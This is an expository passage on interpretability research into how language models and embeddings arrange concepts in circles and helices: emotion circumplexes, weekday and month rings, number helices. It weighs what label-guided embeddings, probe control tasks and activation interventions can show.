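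Schneider and colleagues attribute CEBRA's strong decoding to the guarantee that label-guided training recovers the label. That guarantee requires training to reach the minimum of the loss for the true distribution, which may not be possible with a few hundred trials. A poor embedding is therefore weak evidence that the neurons carry no information about a label. For example, CEBRA's accuracy on the mouse's choice was barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance, but a linear decoder found information about the choice in the same neurons.

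## What do circular labels show about language models?

If training used a circular label to produce a circle, that circle is little evidence of how a language model arranges the concept. Circles for weekdays and months are better evidence because researchers found them before fitting any circular label, and because moving an activation around such a circle changes the model's answer. Even then, the model may not calculate its answer by moving around the circle.

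### A circle built from emotion labels

Psychologists often arrange emotions in a circle. In James Russell's circumplex model, one axis is valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and the other is arousal (how agitated it is), so similar emotions are neighbours and opposites face each other. In *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?*, Yamauchi and Aizawa (2026) trained text embeddings to follow such a circle and measured what the embeddings lost as a result.

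The circle has twelve emotions, 30 degrees apart: love, joy, excitement, surprise, anger, fear, disgust, sadness, boredom, calmness, relief and trust. It differs from Russell's in places because few datasets label texts as "sleepy" or "serene". The texts came from literature, conversations, social media and a synthetic dataset written by seven language models. Each dataset covered eight to twelve of the emotions, with about 500 training texts and 100 test texts per emotion.

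Yamauchi and Aizawa started from six pretrained models and added one new layer block to each. They trained the two smallest models in full, but only the new block for the other four. They compared three losses:

- SINCERE treats the emotions as separate classes. It pulls texts with the same emotion together and pushes all other pairs apart equally, so it contains no circle.
- SoftCSE also pushes different emotions apart, but with a weight proportional to 1 − cos Δθ, where Δθ is the angle between them on the circle. With twelve equally common emotions, opposites get about 15 times the weight of neighbours.
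- CircularCSE minimises (eᵢ · eⱼ − cos Δθ)² for every pair of texts, where eᵢ and eⱼ are their embeddings. The loss is zero only if the embeddings form the prescribed circle.

The table gives two scores for three of the models, averaged over the datasets. The first, from 0 to 1, measures how well automatic clustering of the test texts recovers the emotions. The second is the correlation between distances in the embedding and distances on the psychological circle.

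| Training | mE5 | Qwen3-Embedding-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 0.342 / 0.574 | 0.495 / 0.522 | 0.094 / 0.217 |
| SINCERE | 0.760 / 0.317 | 0.756 / 0.305 | 0.725 / 0.358 |
| SoftCSE | 0.755 / 0.477 | 0.751 / 0.552 | 0.710 / 0.548 |
| CircularCSE | 0.717 / 0.757 | 0.643 / 0.747 | 0.579 / 0.728 |

CircularCSE matched the circle best but separated the emotions worst. This is because neighbours on a circle of twelve emotions are only 30 degrees apart, whereas separate classes can all be slightly more than 90 degrees apart in a space with enough dimensions. The gap in clustering therefore shrank when Yamauchi and Aizawa used fewer emotions, and CircularCSE held up better when they reduced the embeddings to a few dimensions.

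Plots of the CircularCSE embeddings show a clear circle of emotions. This is good evidence that the trained model can recognise the emotions in new texts. It is not evidence that the original model arranged them in a circle, because the loss prescribed the angle between every pair. The low correlations after SINCERE also do not show that the original model had no circle, because SINCERE rewards equal distances between all emotions and so tends to erase any earlier arrangement.

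The first row of the table is more relevant because those models had no training on emotion labels in this study. Their correlations of up to 0.574 look like modest support for a circle, but besides steps around the circle, the distance measure adds four steps between a positive and a negative emotion, and two between a neutral emotion and either of these.

If six neighbouring emotions are positive and the other six negative, a perfect circle would have a correlation of 0.84, and an embedding with only two points, one for the positive emotions and one for the negative, would have one of 0.90. The pretrained models' correlations could therefore come entirely from a difference between pleasant and unpleasant texts.

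Another result depends less on the prescribed angles. Yamauchi and Aizawa trained CircularCSE on twelve of one dataset's 38 emotion labels, then plotted all 38. The model put most of the unseen emotions in plausible places, so it must have related them to similar emotions from training. But each unseen emotion could have had close neighbours among the twelve. Leaving out a whole arc of the circle would be more informative, as would retraining with the twelve emotions in a scrambled order and comparing the losses on new texts.

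### CEBRA on emotion words

Few researchers seem to have applied CEBRA or similar label-guided embeddings to the activations of language models. In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025), Wu, Wang and colleagues applied CEBRA to Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B. They passed the activations for single words through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They then trained three-dimensional CEBRA-Behaviour embeddings on 9,215 English and 6,780 Chinese words, with 26 emotion categories as the label.

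Words with similar valence appeared near each other, and every dimension correlated significantly with human ratings of both valence and arousal. If the 26 emotions entered CEBRA as separate classes, the label contained no order, so a smooth gradient of valence would have to come from the activations, which makes the result more informative than a circle produced by the loss.

The significance tests are weak evidence for such a gradient, though. CEBRA pulls words with the same emotion together, and those words have similar valence. If it placed the 26 groups at random, a typical dimension would still have a correlation of about 0.2 with the groups' average valence. The tests also treat the 9,215 words as independent, so even a correlation of 0.05 is highly significant. A fairer test would shuffle the 26 groups' positions and compare the real correlations with the shuffled ones.

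Wu and colleagues have better evidence, which doesn't depend on CEBRA. They used the autoencoder's features directly to predict human ratings of words left out of training. They also added features for a chosen emotion to the models' activations, and a separate classifier detected more of that emotion in the models' sentences. This second result shows that the features affect the output, but it doesn't test the three-dimensional arrangement, because the features did not come from the CEBRA embedding.

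*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) is the closest example for artificial agents. Its supplement includes CEBRA models of recurrent networks trained on tasks about reward locations along a simulated track. Similar work on game-playing agents is scarce.

### Circles found without a circular label

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles for weekdays and months in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Their search began without any labels:

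1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations, or take an existing one.
2. Group the dictionary directions that point in similar ways.
3. Rebuild the activations using only the directions from one group.
4. Plot the principal components of the result and look for shapes that do not split into simpler parts.

In one group, the activations for the seven days of the week formed a circle in calendar order. Engels and colleagues used the names of the days only to identify the points. In other groups, months formed circles in both models, and twentieth-century years formed one in GPT-2. Engels and colleagues picked out these groups by eye, but an automatic score for shapes that do not split also ranked the GPT-2 groups for days, months and years 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000.

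In a space with thousands of dimensions, a linear map can almost always send the seven weekday averages to the corners of a regular heptagon in any of the 360 cyclic orders. A perfect ring fitted with the calendar as the label is therefore almost no evidence that the model itself arranges the days in calendar order.

If the plot comes first, calendar order has a 1 in 360 chance of appearing by accident. Choosing the clearest of four plots would raise that to about 1 in 90, which is still fairly small. For twelve months, the chance is negligible.

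A simple check in the original activations requires no fitting. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, averaged the activations for each day and looked for the shortest closed route through the seven averages. The route followed calendar order for every ring they studied in three models. They used labels to compute the averages but not to place them.

Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to language models' activations for numbers. They chose its periods by putting the activations in numerical order and looking for repeating patterns, and they included a period of 100 partly because people count in tens. They then used the numbers themselves to fit the helix, so the fit alone is weaker evidence than a circle that appears before fitting. However, they also tested the helix on new numbers. A helix fitted to 80 per cent of the numbers still worked better than principal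 components when they used it to replace activations for the other 20 per cent.

The studies used labels at different steps:

| Shape | Labels used to find or build it | Labels used afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion circle | Angle of each emotion, in two of the three losses | Emotions and their distances, for scoring |
| CEBRA map of emotion words | Emotion category, to choose pairs | Valence and arousal ratings, for correlations |
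| Weekday and month circles | None, except names to identify the points | Angle of each day or month, to fit a map for interventions |
| Number helix | The number, to find the periods and fit the curve | The correct sum, to score interventions |

### Random labels as a control

Language model researchers have long worried that a probe's success might come from its training labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control task in which every word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

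This control gives each word a fixed random label, so it resembles the fixed permutation of label bins described earlier more than a bin-by-bin shuffle. It is uninformative with only seven words, because a linear probe can learn any seven labels. The probe would score perfectly on both the real task and the control, so its selectivity would be zero even if the days formed a ring.

Another problem is that success on the control task doesn't prove that a probe is too powerful. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model reached 74 per cent accuracy on the control task, only about 20 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. Yet other tests in the paper suggested that this probe learned little by itself. It could still succeed on the control task because activations usually identify the word, so a probe can decode a random label attached to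 that word.

Selectivity is still in use, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as a baseline for probes. Some newer controls test a specific alternative explanation. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help it answer correctly. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes outperform this control, so position alone does not explain their performance.

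### Moving an activation around the ring

A probe can show that a model's activations contain the day of the week, but not that the model uses this information. GPT-2 has a weekday circle, yet it answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly. Engels and colleagues therefore intervened on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which answered 31 and 29 of the questions correctly. An intervention works like this:

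1. Take the activations at the name of the day in questions such as "Two days from Monday is", and reduce them to five principal components.
2. Fit a linear map from these components to a circle, using each day's angle as the label.
3. Run the model on the question, but change the activation at "Monday" so that the map puts it at Thursday's position. Replace the rest of that activation with its average over all the questions.
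4. Let the model finish. If it uses the circle to identify the day, its answer should move from Wednesday to Saturday.

In early layers, this change moved the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a question about the other day. It usually worked better than replacing all five principal components. The circle therefore contains most of what these models use to identify the day.

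Reducing the activations to five components was meant to prevent overfitting, but it gives limited protection. The seven weekday averages differ along at most six dimensions. If the five components cover five of these, a ring with the days in random order would still fit with an average R² of 83 per cent. In a single plane, the average would be 33 per cent, so fitting within the plane found by the autoencoder is a much stricter test.

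Engels and colleagues ran that test too. They subtracted the new answer's score from the original answer's, so a negative result means the new answer scored higher. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, where they fitted both maps, the five-component map gave −2.58 and the map within the autoencoder's plane gave −2.01. In layer 6, the same maps gave 0.03 and −2.32. The map within the autoencoder's plane therefore worked slightly better in layer 6 than in layer 8, while the five-component map stopped working.

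In the GPT-J test described earlier, Kantamneni and Tegmark's fitted helix raised the score of the correct sum by 7.2 points. The real activation raised it by 8.3, principal components by 6.1 and a polynomial by 3.1. On multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than principal components (5.2 against 6.7), so it probably leaves out some of the model's information about numbers.

### Where an intervention can mislead

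A successful intervention does not always confirm the order of the points on a ring. Suppose a model had seven separate neurons, one for each day, and a researcher fitted a ring to them in a scrambled order. Moving the activation to Thursday's position on that ring would set the Thursday neuron to 0.43 and all the others to 0.32 or less. If later layers respond to the most active neuron, the answer would change as expected despite the scrambled order.

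It is therefore worth repeating the intervention with a scrambled label. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix lost its effect when they randomised the order of the numbers. Their scrambled helix could not reproduce a hundred activations, but a scrambled ring can easily fit seven.

An intervention can also show that a model uses a position on the ring without showing how. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does not move six steps round the circle, as the circular shape suggests.

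Feucht and colleagues moved activations between different kinds of questions. When they moved the part that carries the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. In the other direction, activations from a question about August made the model answer 14 to an ordinary addition problem. The sum appeared around layer 18, but they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

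Moving August to another position on its circle would still change the answer, because the model would convert the new month to a different number. The intervention by Engels and colleagues therefore supports the claim that the model uses the circle to identify the day or month in the question, but not the claim that it calculates by rotation.

The strength of the intervention matters as well. Feucht and colleagues also changed the model's answers about months by adjusting circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which they had fitted to ordinary addition. They had to make these signals ten times as strong as normal, and such a large change can put the model in a state it never reaches by itself.

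### What lies between the days

A ring drawn through seven points, one for each day of the week, also contains the positions between them, which may mean nothing to the model. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the model represents time as a continuous circle. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* also reports that a model's answers change smoothly as activations move along a fitted curve.

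Gupta and colleagues moved activations around the weekday ring of Llama-3.1-8B in equal steps. In layer 28, close to the output, the model's predictions changed fairly smoothly. In layer 2, they barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days. The smooth result therefore seems to depend on intervening late, when little computation remains to turn a gradual change into a jump.

They also tested whether the gaps between days represent the time of day. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" moved it about as far as clock times did. When the model had to predict an hour, moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in a direction off the ring, calculated from the difference between late and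 early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

When a sentence left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations mostly stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the ring, so they did not fill the gaps between days either. In ordinary web text, the days formed seven separate clusters after Gupta and colleagues removed the shift that each context caused in all seven days.

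The days are in circular order, but Llama-3.1-8B seems to treat them as seven separate states. This apparent separation may come partly from the output, since the model has a word for each day and none for the positions in between. Weekdays are also discrete in ordinary use, so a continuous quantity such as colour could give a different result.
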